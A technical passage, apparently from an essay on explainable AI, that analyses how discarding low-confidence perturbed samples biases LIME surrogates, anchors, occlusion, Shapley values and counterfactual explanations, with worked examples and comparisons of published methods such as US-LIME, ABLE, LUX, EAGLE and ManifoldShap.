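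Credibility depends heavily on the strangeness score. In the iris example, a different score gave the same prediction a credibility of 32%. A common score for classifiers, one minus the model's probability for the label, would be unsuitable here. The highest p-value would belong to the most probable class and rise with its probability, so credibility would rank the samples just as confidence does, apart from ties. In the two-class example, $x=0$ would have the lowest credibility of any input, at 0.16, and $x=6$ would have nearly 1.

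A score based on the input works far better. If $s(x,k)$ is the distance from $x$ to the mean of class $k$, the credibility is about 0.32 at $x=0$ and 0.001 at $x=6$, the lowest possible value with 999 calibration examples. A credibility threshold of 0.05 keeps $x=0$ and drops $x=6$. It discards only about 2.5% of real data, compared with a third for the confidence filter. But this filter relies entirely on the distance, which doesn't use the explained model.

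For images and text, a distance between raw inputs is less meaningful, so researchers often measure distance between a network's internal features instead. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) computes credibility from how well the labels of the nearest training examples agree at each layer of a network. It treats low credibility as a sign that an input is either ambiguous or adversarial, so low credibility, like low confidence, does not show which. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) similarly describes its conformal scores as combining several sources of uncertainty, including variation in the labels. Distances between internal features can also miss unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, such a distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of just 0.54.

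### Uncertainty about the explained input

Uncertainty may be more useful for deciding whether to explain an input. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, estimate the model's unfamiliarity with the explained input $x$ before generating any perturbed samples. If unfamiliarity is high, they either postpone the explanation or use a more thorough method. For random forests, they measure unfamiliarity as the variance between trees. For neural networks, they measure it as the variance of the outputs over 50 runs with random units switched off, far fewer runs than LIME's 5,000 queries.

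A test of the idea used random forests and a fast method for computing Shapley values. It added noise to inputs and counted an explanation as stable if its feature rankings before and after the noise had a rank correlation of at least 0.7. Skipping the half of the inputs with the highest uncertainty raised the share of stable explanations from about 81% to 99.6% on a dataset of beans, and from about 88% to 100% on one of rice varieties. On wine quality, where the labels are subjective, the share rose only from about 64% to 74%.

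The gains were smaller for LIME with a neural network. Skipping half of the inputs raised the average rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.69 for beans and from 0.75 to 0.81 for rice, but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.73 for wine.

Mikriukov and colleagues also report that explanations are more faithful when uncertainty is low. When they replaced the top-ranked features with typical values, the log odds of the prediction changed more for low-uncertainty inputs than for high-uncertainty ones. This test may favour low-uncertainty inputs, because their predictions start with higher log odds and so can fall further.

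The variance between trees isn't a pure measure of unfamiliarity either. If every tree votes for one of two classes with full certainty and a share $p$ votes for the first, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which depends only on the forest's confidence and is highest when the vote is split evenly. The random forest results may therefore largely show that explanations are unstable where the model is unconfident, for whatever reason. That would be a further reason to compute $c(x)$ before explaining a prediction, but it wouldn't justify discarding unconfident samples around an input that the model is sure about.

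Another of their results is more relevant to perturbed samples. They changed inputs in several ways and checked whether average uncertainty rose as explanations got worse. It nearly always did when they added noise, but they used at most seven noise levels, and any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions over so few levels will show a near-perfect correlation. The link was weakest when they shuffled features between inputs, which breaks the relations between features much as LIME's independent sampling does for tabular data.

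## How the filter biases a fitted linear explanation

Discarding low-confidence samples would change the surrogate even if low confidence were a good marker of implausible samples. A linear surrogate is the best linear fit to the model's outputs on the retained samples, and the confidence filter selects those samples based on the same outputs.

### A worked example

Suppose a text has three words that LIME can remove, A, B and C, and the model being explained returns the probability that the text is positive. The probability is 0.95 if the text contains A but not B, and 0.05 if it contains B but not A. If A and B are both present or both missing, the probability is 0.7 with C and 0.3 without it.

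| Words left in the text | Positive probability | Confidence | Filter at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (full text) | 0.70 | 0.70 | Discards |
| A, B | 0.30 | 0.70 | Discards |
| A, C | 0.95 | 0.95 | Keeps |
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | Keeps |
| B, C | 0.05 | 0.95 | Keeps |
| B | 0.05 | 0.95 | Keeps |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | Discards |
| None | 0.30 | 0.70 | Discards |

With all eight samples weighted equally, least squares gives

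$$g = 0.40 + 0.45A - 0.45B + 0.20C,$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.92. This is a decent summary. A counts for the positive class, B counts against it, and C helps somewhat less.

A filter at 0.8 leaves four samples. C makes no difference in those samples, so the surrogate's coefficient for C drops to 0, and its $R^2$ rises to 1.00. Yet removing C from the full text lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.3, which reverses the prediction.

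The filter also makes the effects of A and B impossible to separate, because every remaining text contains exactly one of them. The formulas $0.05+0.9A$ and $0.95-0.9B$ both fit perfectly, and so does any weighted average of the two. A small ridge penalty, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, gives coefficients of +0.45 for A and −0.45 for B. The lasso penalises the sum of absolute values, which is 0.9 for all of these formulas, so it does not favour any of them. The user may therefore read that A matters, that B matters or that both do, depending on how the software fits the model.

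The filter can also remove the information needed to explain a confident prediction. The full text has a confidence of only 0.7, so a user who checked $c(x)$ first wouldn't have filtered at 0.8. Suppose instead that the explained text contains only A and C, and the same model gives it a probability of 0.95. The four possible samples have outputs of 0.95, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.3, and the unfiltered coefficients are again +0.45 for A and +0.20 for C. The filter keeps only the two samples that contain A. Both score 0.95, so the surrogate is a constant, the explanation is empty, and $R^2$ is undefined because the outputs don't vary.

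### Why the coefficients change

C's coefficient of 0.20 is an average. C has an effect of 0.4 in the half of the samples where A and B are both present or both missing, and no effect in the other half. The filter removes the samples where C has an effect.

This follows partly from the rule itself. With two classes and a threshold of 0.8, the filter discards every sample with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, so the probabilities of any two remaining samples differ either by at most 0.2 or by at least 0.6. If removing a word shifts the probability by 0.4, the filter must discard at least one of the two samples needed to measure that shift. The same gap exists with more classes, because when one class has a probability of at least 0.8, every other class has at most 0.2.

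The filter also tends to shrink the coefficients of words that only adjust the probability. In a logistic model, a slight change to a feature moves the probability by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.05 at 0.95, so the filter removes the region where small changes affect the probability most. The remaining samples mainly show the contrast between the two confident groups, so words that decide which group a text falls into keep large coefficients.

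A related bias in statistics comes from selecting data on a noisy outcome. Suppose test scores rise with hours of study but also depend on luck, and a researcher looks only at people with high scores. Those who studied little are in the data only if they were lucky, so study appears to matter less than it does. This happens even if the true relationship is a straight line.

That isn't what happens here. Most explained models return the same output every time for the same input, so there is no luck to select on. If the output really were a linear function of the words, the surrogate would recover the same coefficients from any subset of samples, provided that the subset varied enough to identify them. The harm comes from fitting a simple surrogate to a model that isn't simple, and then changing the region of the fit. In general, with $z'$ for the string of ones and zeros, the unpenalised coefficients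 are

$$\beta_{\text{kept}}=\operatorname{Cov}(z'\mid \text{kept})^{-1}\,\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(z',f(z)\mid \text{kept}\bigr),$$

and the filter changes both factors. It can make the words correlated with each other, as it did with A and B, and it can change how each word relates to the output.

The surrogate's own errors do play a role similar to luck. On the four samples that pass the filter, the unfiltered surrogate is 0.1 too high when C is present and 0.1 too low when C is missing. Refitting to those samples corrects the error by lowering C's coefficient by 0.2, to exactly zero. If the explained model gives random outputs, as a language model can when it samples its answers, the classic bias adds to this effect.

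### When the ranking survives

There is a case in which the filter does no harm to the ranking of features. Suppose the model's output depends on a single weighted sum of the features, $f(z)=h(w\cdot z)$, where $h$ never decreases. Logistic regression has this form. Suppose also that the samples come from isotropic Gaussian noise, meaning independent noise with the same spread in every feature. The argument then goes as follows:

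1. Split each sample's displacement from $x$ into $t$, the distance along the direction of $w$, and $r$, the remainder at right angles to it.
2. The output depends only on $t$. So does the confidence, and the filter therefore selects on $t$ alone.
3. With isotropic Gaussian noise, $r$ is independent of $t$ and averages zero. Selecting on $t$ leaves the distribution of $r$ as it was, so $r$ stays uncorrelated with both $t$ and the output.
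4. Least squares therefore finds no slope at right angles to $w$, and the coefficients are

$$\beta_{\text{kept}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(t,f\mid\text{kept})}{\operatorname{Var}(t\mid\text{kept})}\cdot\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The fraction is positive as long as the output varies among the kept samples. The filter can make all the coefficients larger or smaller by the same factor, but it can't change their order, signs or ratios.

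The result still holds with LIME's proximity kernel if the kernel uses straight-line distance, because weighting Gaussian samples by a Gaussian kernel is equivalent to drawing them from a narrower Gaussian. It also holds for correlated Gaussian noise with ordinary least squares, although a ridge penalty can change the direction in that case.

How much the coefficients shrink or grow depends on the model. Suppose the model follows the curve from the earlier two-class example, $1/(1+e^{-2t})$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the explained input is on the decision boundary. A threshold of 0.8 then discards 51% of the samples, but the slope only falls from 0.303 to 0.290. The main drawback in this case is that the slope is estimated from about half as many samples.

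The Gaussian assumption matters a great deal, though, and word deletion violates it. Suppose a text has two removable words and the log odds of the positive class are a single weighted sum, $-1+3A+B$. The probabilities are 0.27 with neither word, 0.50 with B alone, 0.88 with A alone and 0.95 with both. Without a filter, A gets a coefficient of 0.53 and B gets 0.15. A filter at 0.8 keeps only the two samples that contain A. The surrogate can't estimate A's effect from these samples because A never varies. B gets 0.07, so the explanation contains only the less important word.

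When many words have similar weight, the sum behaves more like a Gaussian variable, and the filter probably biases the explanation less. The risk is greatest when one or two parts dominate the prediction, which is when people would expect an explanation to be easy. LIME's default method for tabular data is also at risk because it fits the surrogate to strings of ones and zeros.

### Why fidelity on the kept samples flatters the filter

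In the three-word example, the filtered surrogate had the better $R^2$ and the worse explanation. This can easily happen, because $R^2$ compares the surrogate's mean squared error with the variance of the outputs:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of } f(z)}.$$

A filter that keeps both extremes and removes the middle raises the variance, from 0.121 to 0.203 in the example. The $R^2$ of a surrogate with a mean squared error of 0.01 on both sets would therefore rise from 0.92 to 0.95, even though the surrogate fits no better. If almost all the kept samples favour one class, the variance becomes very small, and $R^2$ can fall sharply even if the errors are tiny. So the $R^2$ values of a filtered and an unfiltered surrogate aren't comparable when each is computed on its own samples.

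Using squared error instead of $R^2$ fixes the problem with the variance but not the problem of which samples count. Burger points out that a surrogate's overall error is the average of its errors in each region, weighted by the region's share of the samples. With a retention rate of $r$, this gives

$$D_{\text{all}}=r\,D_{\text{kept}}+(1-r)\,D_{\text{discarded}},$$

and the score on the kept samples leaves out the second term. In the three-word example, the filtered surrogate with coefficients of +0.45 and −0.45 has an error of 0 on the kept samples and 0.04 on the discarded ones. Its overall error is 0.02, twice that of the unfiltered surrogate. The version that gives all the weight to A does far worse. It has the same perfect score on the kept samples, but an $R^2$ of exactly 0 on all eight, no better than always guessing 0.5.

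An experiment by Burger shows how much an overall score can hide, even without a filter. It used a small neural network trained on two interlocking half-moons of points, a standard test problem with two features. Burger chose 50 inputs to explain, all with a predicted probability between 0.49 and 0.51, and generated samples by adding Gaussian noise to each. For each input, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 samples, scored it on another 4,500, and then broke the scores down by distance from the explained input.

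| Distance from the explained input | Share of samples | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

Skill compares the surrogate with a constant guess, the model's average output on the fitting samples. A skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees perfectly with the model, and 0 means it does no better than the constant. Near the explained input, where a local explanation is supposed to hold, the surrogate was only modestly better than the constant, and its squared error was about twice the overall figure. At the explained inputs themselves, it was off by 19 percentage points on average. When Burger fitted the surrogate to the model's probabilities instead of its class decisions, the error near the input was almost the same.

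Burger didn't test a confidence filter, and the bands measure distance, not confidence. But the explained inputs all lie on the decision boundary, so many of the nearest samples presumably have low confidence. A filter would tend to remove the samples where the surrogate does worst, so the surrogate's score on the rest would improve even without refitting. The pattern may well be weaker for inputs far from any boundary.

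### Methods that do the reverse

Other researchers looked at poor fidelity near the boundary and concluded that surrogates need more samples on which the model is uncertain. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) found that LIME, also tested on half-moons, was less faithful close to the explained input than over a wide area. LIME's boundaries for three different inputs had similar slopes, although the model's boundary ran in a different direction near each one. The researchers argue that features with a global influence hide those that matter only locally.

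Their method searches outwards from $x$ in growing spheres until it finds an input that the model assigns to another class. It then draws samples evenly from a small sphere around that input to fit the surrogate. Sampling around the boundary gives both classes, which sampling around $x$ might not. Laugel and colleagues measured how well each surrogate matched the model's classes close to the explained inputs. On a credit dataset, LIME scored 0.67 and their method scored 0.85. On news articles, the scores were 0.64 and 0.79. Tuning LIME's kernel width closed only a small part of the gap on those datasets, but most of the gap on the half-moons.

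US-LIME comes closest to a reversed confidence filter, because it favours samples near both the explained input and the decision boundary. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) describes it as a two-step filter based on uncertainty. It estimates closeness to the boundary from the class probabilities, so it uses the same information as the confidence filter but prefers the samples that filter discards. *US-LIME* (Saadatfar and Kiani Zadegan, 2024), which introduced the method, reports better fidelity than LIME and three of its variants, with no loss of stability.

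Three papers by other groups include US-LIME as a baseline, and their results for it disagree. *ITL-LIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on small datasets of diabetes patients and students with and without depression, using two types of classifier. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used six standard tabular datasets and three types of neural network. Chugh and colleagues explained random forests on four tabular datasets and neural networks on two image datasets. All three papers measure stability as the overlap between the top features of repeated explanations, where 1 means identical lists.

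| Comparison | Fidelity, US-LIME vs LIME | Stability, US-LIME vs LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | F1 of 0.74 vs 0.67; better in 8 of 8 settings | 0.96 vs 0.84 |
| Khadka and colleagues | $R^2$ of 0.52 vs 0.50; better in 8 of 18 settings | 0.88 vs 0.88 |
| Chugh and colleagues, tables | – | 0.48 vs 0.68 |
| Chugh and colleagues, images | – | 0.75 vs 0.72 |

The papers conflict partly because their set-ups differ. Raza and colleagues compared the top three features over repeated runs, Chugh and colleagues compared the top five with a budget of only 500 queries, and Khadka and colleagues compared the top five before and after adding slight noise to the input. But these differences may not explain the whole conflict. The papers disagree even more about D-LIME, which uses clusters of real data instead of random sampling. Raza and colleagues report a perfect stability of 1.00 in every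 setting, while Chugh and colleagues report between 0.12 and 0.41. With gaps that large between implementations, the evidence doesn't establish that preferring uncertain samples beats plain LIME, let alone that avoiding them does.

ITL-LIME, Raza and colleagues' own method, performed best in their comparison and uses neither rule. It is for cases where data is scarce but a larger, related dataset exists, such as when the model covers patients in Guam and the larger dataset covers patients in the mainland US. It clusters the larger dataset, takes the real records from the cluster that best matches $x$, adds the nearest real records from the small dataset, and weights them all by similarity to $x$. Its average F1 was 0.78 and its stability was 1.00. Real records may therefore help more than either confidence rule, although ITL-LIME also changes how the samples are weighted.

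### Bracketing the boundary

ABLE, the method of Khadka and colleagues, constructs samples at the boundary instead of waiting for random ones to land there:

1. Add bounded Gaussian noise to $x$ to get 150 nearby points.
2. For each point, run an adversarial attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the model predict another class.
3. From the result, run a second attack back to the original class. The two end points now lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary.
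4. Fit a logistic regression to the 300 end points and read off its coefficients.

ABLE's average $R^2$ was between 0.83 and 0.91, depending on the attack, compared with about 0.5 for LIME and US-LIME. Some version of ABLE had the best fidelity in 16 of the 18 settings. The lowest average came from the only attack that can run on queries alone, without the model's gradients.

These figures overstate ABLE's advantage. Khadka and colleagues scored ABLE on fresh noisy points within a small radius of $x$, but scored each baseline on samples from that baseline's own neighbourhood. LIME's neighbourhood is far wider, so it is harder to fit accurately with a linear surrogate. The comparison has the same weakness as scoring a filter on the samples it kept, because each method is tested on different samples.

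ABLE also does nothing to keep its samples plausible. The experiments encode categories as numbers before adding noise. All 22 features of the mushroom dataset are categories, so a perturbed sample can fall between two codes and not correspond to any possible mushroom. If anything, adversarial attacks make this worse, because they search for any change that flips the prediction, even one that could not occur.

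*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* handles plausibility and uncertainty separately. It first takes the real records of each class nearest to $x$ and adds any dense cluster that overlaps with them. It then adds extra samples around low-confidence records, pushing these samples towards the boundary along the direction in which the features' Shapley values fall, and fits a decision tree to the resulting data.

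On 57 real datasets, LUX had the best average rank for fidelity among four rule-based explanation methods, with 3.40 on a scale where 4 is best. The runner-up scored 2.54. The tests didn't include LIME, and they don't separate the effect of the extra low-confidence samples from that of LUX's other features. LUX also needs the training data and gets slow on large datasets. Still, its design suggests that the conflict can be resolved by using real data to keep the samples plausible, and then using confidence to identify where more of them would be useful.

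Chugh and colleagues object to choosing samples by the explained model's uncertainty at all. If the model is unsure because an input is ambiguous, further samples there won't reduce the ambiguity. What an explanation method can reduce is the surrogate's own uncertainty about its coefficients. Their method, EAGLE, uses the same Bayesian linear surrogate as BayesLIME, and picks the candidate $z$ that maximises

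$$\pi_x(z)\; z^{\top}V z,$$

where $V$ is the current covariance of the coefficients, apart from a constant factor. They prove that, when choosing one sample at a time, this gives the largest expected gain in information about the coefficients. BayesLIME's own rule leaves out the proximity weight $\pi_x(z)$ for new candidates and can therefore choose distant ones. EAGLE's stability on the four tables was between 0.78 and 0.82, compared with 0.65 to 0.77 for LIME.

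The rule is also close to the opposite of a confidence filter because it depends only on the inputs chosen so far and never on the model's outputs. In the three-word example, we can apply the rule starting from the four samples that pass the filter, with all samples weighted equally. Those samples give the least information about texts that contain both A and B, and the rule gives its highest score to the text with only C removed. The filter discards this sample, even though comparing it with the full text reveals C's effect.

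### What each approach can answer

If one keeps only the uncertain samples in the three-word example, the four with a confidence below 0.8 remain. Among these, A and B are always both present or both missing, and the output depends only on C.

| Samples used for the fit | A | B | C | $R^2$ on those samples | $R^2$ on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | +0.45 | −0.45 | +0.20 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
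| Confidence at least 0.8 | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Confidence below 0.8 | 0 | 0 | +0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last two rows use a very small ridge penalty. Both selected surrogates fit their own samples perfectly, and they share no important words.

Neither surrogate is wrong about the samples it describes. The filtered surrogate shows what separates the texts that the model confidently classifies as positive from those it confidently classifies as negative, which could be useful to someone who wants to know what the model treats as a clear case. The surrogate fitted to uncertain samples shows what tips the decision when the evidence is balanced, which is closer to what a rejected loan applicant near the cut-off would want to know. But a surrogate built at the boundary describes people quite unlike an applicant who is far from the cut-off.

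The two selections conflict because low confidence is taken as a sign of implausibility in one and of closeness to the boundary in the other, and you can't tell from confidence alone which is right for a given sample. Someone who wants the average effect of each feature around $x$ shouldn't select on confidence in either direction.

### Checks for anyone who filters

Every filtered explanation should include the retention rate, overall and for each predicted class, since it is the easiest thing to report. A rate of 95% leaves little room for bias, but the lost samples could still all be ones that lack an important word, so how often each part is present among the kept samples is also worth counting. If a part is present in all of them, like A in the two-word example, the explanation should list its effect as unknown, not zero. Pairs of parts need the same check, because A and B in the three-word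 example each varied but never independently.

The threshold $\tau$ is arbitrary, so the user should try several values, starting with no filter. This requires no new queries if the model's outputs are still stored. In the three-word example, C's coefficient stays at 0.20 for every threshold up to 0.7 and then drops straight to 0. When the explanation depends on the threshold like this, the user should report both versions. If the ranking stays the same over a wide range of thresholds, the choice of $\tau$ probably doesn't matter much.

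A change in the coefficients could also come from having fewer samples. To rule this out, one can discard as many samples at random as the filter did, refit the surrogate, and repeat perhaps 100 times. If the three-word example had 1,000 samples spread evenly over the eight texts, random halves would nearly always give C a coefficient within about 0.02 of 0.20, so a drop to 0 clearly comes from the filter. A stricter test randomly discards as many samples as the filter did at each level of perturbation. If this reproduces the filtered explanation, the filter is mostly removing heavily damaged samples, which the user could do without querying the model.

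To measure fidelity, Burger recommends scoring a surrogate on inputs not used to fit it, both across the whole neighbourhood and near the explained input. Shrestha and colleagues set a good example by drawing 50,000 fresh samples around each explained input and comparing every surrogate with the explained model on samples from the same distribution. Filtered and unfiltered surrogates should be tested on the same unfiltered samples, with error reported separately for samples above and below $\tau$.

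This test is somewhat unfair to the filter if many of the fresh samples are implausible, since the filter is meant to exclude such samples. Where real records are available, the user should also score both surrogates on those nearest to $x$, including ones on which the model is unconfident. If the filtered surrogate does worse on perturbed samples but better on real records, the filter may be working as intended, but worse scores on both give no reason to use it.

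For text and images, a test that needs fewer queries is to remove each part of $x$ on its own and record how the output changes, using one query per part. This misses interactions, but in the three-word example it would show that removing C lowers the output by 0.4, which contradicts the filtered coefficient of 0.

If a linear surrogate fits the unfiltered samples badly, one can use a more flexible surrogate instead of dropping the samples that don't fit. Shrestha and colleagues use a piecewise linear surrogate that can bend and include interactions between features. On average, its root mean squared error was 32% lower than that of LEMON, which samples in the same way but fits an ordinary linear surrogate. A surrogate with interactions could fit all eight samples in the three-word example exactly. It would be harder to read than three coefficients, but it would show that C matters only when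 A and B are both present or both missing.

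## Effects on rules, Shapley values and counterfactuals

A linear surrogate combines all the retained samples into one set of coefficients. Other local explanation methods use perturbed samples to test a rule, compute averages, or find one changed input that gets a different prediction. The confidence filter affects each of these differently.

### Rules

Anchors, the rules described earlier, must reach a set precision. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin define the precision of a rule $A$ as follows, where $\hat y$ is the predicted class:

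$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=P\bigl(\hat y(z)=\hat y(x)\;\big|\;z\text{ satisfies }A\bigr).$$

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time until the precision is very likely to be at least 0.95. If several rules qualify, it selects the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of all perturbed samples that satisfy the rule.

Suppose 1,000 samples satisfy a rule and 930 of them keep the original prediction. The precision is 0.93, so the rule fails. The filter then drops 100 samples on which the model is unconfident, 45 of which had kept the prediction. Of the remaining 900, 885 keep it, so the precision rises to 0.983 and the rule passes, although neither the rule nor the model has changed.

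The filter raises precision whenever the discarded samples keep the prediction less often than the others. This is usually the case with two classes, because the model is least confident near the boundary where its prediction changes. But the filter can also lower precision. If the model had been confident on all 70 failures, and all 100 discarded samples had kept the prediction, the precision would have dropped to 830 out of 900, or 0.922.

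The original rule means that the model nearly always makes the same prediction when the conditions hold. The filtered rule covers only inputs on which the model is also confident. Readers can't check the model's confidence without querying it, which would also give them the prediction. This undermines a main advantage of anchors, that people can tell exactly when a rule applies. In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors helped people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely than linear explanations did.

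If the 100 discarded samples are nonsense, 0.983 is the better estimate of how the rule performs on real inputs. If they are ordinary borderline cases, the filter has hidden 55 of the rule's 70 failures. Confidence alone can't distinguish these cases, so the explanation should report the precision with and without the filter, along with the 90% retention rate.

If a rule is meant to guarantee confident predictions, a sample should count as a success only if it keeps the prediction and the model is confident. The same rule then scores 0.885 (885 out of 1,000), and the search has to add more conditions. The filter has the opposite effect, making the requirement easier to meet.

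The filter can also change which rule the search returns. Seldon's *Anchors*, the documentation for one implementation, says that a long rule with low coverage may mean that $x$ is close to the decision boundary, where small changes flip the prediction. The filter removes many of the samples with flipped predictions, so the search may stop earlier and return a shorter rule that gives no sign that $x$ is close to the boundary.

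Filtering can also raise a rule's coverage. If 1,000 of 10,000 samples satisfy a rule, its coverage is 0.10. If the filter keeps 900 of those but only 5,400 of the other 9,000, the coverage becomes 900 out of 6,300, or 0.14. Coverage normally depends only on whether samples meet the rule's conditions, so measuring it takes no model queries, and there is no good reason to filter the samples used for it.

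The filter may not remove the strangest image samples. To explain why a network recognised a beagle, Ribeiro and colleagues kept some patches of the photograph and covered the rest with other pictures. Some of the results showed the dog underwater, in the sky or with a human body, but the network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90%, so a filter at 0.9 would keep them all. They chose these images for their high probabilities, however, so the examples don't show how common such cases are. The filter matters less for anchors on tabular data, because the method fills in the columns the rule doesn't fix from a real record.

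### Occlusion

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods that measure a feature's influence by removing it from the input. The simplest is occlusion, which hides one part at a time, for example by setting it to zero, and records how much the output falls:

$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ without part }i).$$

Each importance value depends on one perturbed sample, so a filter that drops the sample also drops the value. Suppose a model gives a photograph a 0.95 probability of showing a dog. Hiding an ear lowers this to 0.93, and hiding the head lowers it to 0.60. With two classes and a threshold of 0.8, the filter discards the sample without the head. The explanation then gives the ear an importance of 0.02 and the head no value, although the head matters far more. The filter would keep the sample without the head if the model had confidently switched to the other class, so it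 removes evidence only about parts whose loss leaves the model undecided.

### Filtering inside a Shapley average

Shapley values also remove features, but they consider every combination. If there are $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the value of knowing only the features in $S$, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

In the interventional version described earlier, $v(S)$ is the model's average output with the features in $S$ fixed and the others drawn from the data. A confidence filter averages only over the samples that pass:

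$$v_\tau(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\,\mathbf 1\{c(z)\ge\tau\}\bigr]}{P\bigl(c(z)\ge\tau\bigr)},$$

where $z$ combines the fixed and drawn values, and $\mathbf 1$ is one if the sample passes and zero otherwise.

This can reduce a feature's contribution to zero even when the feature raises every output. Suppose that, before feature $i$ is fixed, half of the samples have an output of 0.9 and half have 0.6. Fixing it raises these outputs to 0.95 and 0.85. The average rises from 0.75 to 0.90, so the feature's contribution is 0.15. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter removes the samples at 0.6 from the first average but nothing from the second. Both averages are then 0.90, and the contribution is zero.

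*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) defines the closest published method, ManifoldShap. It uses the same kind of restricted average, but keeps samples in a chosen region, usually one where real data is dense, instead of samples on which the model is confident.

Taufiq and colleagues prove that such a restriction changes the sum of the Shapley values. Normally they sum to the difference between $f(x)$ and the model's average output, but after filtering, that average covers only the samples that pass. Suppose a lender's model gives 700 applicants a default risk of 0.05, 100 a risk of 0.95 and 200 a risk of 0.5. The average is 0.23, but it falls to 0.16 if the filter drops the 200 uncertain cases. For an applicant with a risk of 0.90, the Shapley values then sum to 0.74 instead of 0.67. The explanation should therefore state which average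 it uses.

One advantage of a confidence filter over a density filter is that, with interventional sampling, it gives a feature the model ignores a Shapley value of exactly zero, apart from sampling noise. If a classifier's probabilities don't depend on a feature, its confidence doesn't either, so fixing that feature changes neither the outputs nor which samples pass. With a density filter, an ignored feature can get a nonzero value because fixing it affects which samples count as realistic. For 4% of 500 inputs in a test with two strongly correlated features, ManifoldShap, which filters by density, ranked the feature the model ignored above the one it used.

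A deceptive classifier can get past a confidence filter by being confident on generated samples. Taufiq and colleagues built deceptive classifiers that always return 0 or 1, so the filter would remove nothing. These classifiers relied only on race for realistic inputs and on irrelevant columns for all others. On the COMPAS data, ordinary interventional Shapley values ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race, while ManifoldShap never ranked an irrelevant column first.

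### Subsets with no confident samples

If no samples for a subset $S$ pass the filter, $v_\tau(S)$ is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined. This is most likely when the method always removes a feature in the same way, such as by deleting a word, because each subset then has only one sample. In the three-word example used earlier for linear surrogates, a threshold of 0.8 leaves values for only four of the eight subsets: A, B, A with C, and B with C.

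A Shapley calculation can't simply leave out the missing subsets. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution when features are added one at a time, over all possible orders. In any single order, the contributions add up to $v(\text{all})-v(\text{none})$, because each value in between is added once and subtracted once. A missing subset removes both the step into it and the step out of it, so the remaining contributions are no longer guaranteed to add up to this difference.

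In the three-word example, each of A's contributions compares a subset that passed the filter with one that didn't, so none of them can be calculated. The same is true of B. Two of C's contributions can still be calculated, and both are zero.

Some software could return numbers anyway. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a weighted regression over subsets and forces the total to match the outputs for the full and empty texts. If it keeps those two outputs but leaves out the other two unconfident subsets, the results are:

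| Word | All subsets | Two unconfident subsets left out |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.52 | +0.65 |
| B | −0.38 | −0.25 |
| C | +0.27 | 0 |

C has lost all its importance in the second column, but nothing there would alert the user. The values still add up to 0.40, the difference between the outputs for the full and empty texts, and the regression fits the remaining subsets perfectly. Replacing the missing outputs with a guess such as 0.5 would be no better, since the explanation would then depend on outputs that the model never gave.

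The problem is worse if the model is not confident about $x$ itself. When all features are fixed, the only possible sample is $x$, which the filter removes, so $v(\text{all})$ is undefined and the last step of every feature ordering can't be computed. The definition of ManifoldShap rules this out by requiring $x$ to lie inside the region. Exempting $x$ from the confidence filter isn't a good solution, because the model will often be uncertain about samples that keep nearly all of its features too. The last steps would then compare $x$ with only the few similar samples that passed the filter.

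Random replacements make empty subsets less likely, but they can take a lot of computation. Taufiq and colleagues describe a procedure that redraws the replacement values until a sample falls in the allowed region. ManifoldShap can check the draws without querying the explained model, whereas a confidence filter must query it for each draw.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that receives a different class. For a rejected loan applicant, it might say that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, search for an input $x'$ that is close to $x$ and has an output close to a target $y'$:

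$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),$$

where $d$ is a distance and the search raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target.

A counterfactual search may try many inputs, but the explanation contains only the final one. A confidence requirement therefore applies to the example the user sees, and there is no fit or average for it to distort. Unlike a filter for LIME, this requirement should also be class-specific, because the user wants a particular outcome.

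Requiring a counterfactual to reach a higher confidence makes the change to the input larger. Suppose the probability of approval is $1/(1+e^{-t})$, where $t$ summarises the application, and the applicant starts at $t=-1$ with a probability of 0.27. To reach a probability $\tau$, they have to increase $t$ by $\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}+1$.

| Required probability | Distance |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
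| 0.80 | 2.39 |
| 0.90 | 3.20 |
| 0.95 | 3.94 |
| 0.99 | 5.60 |

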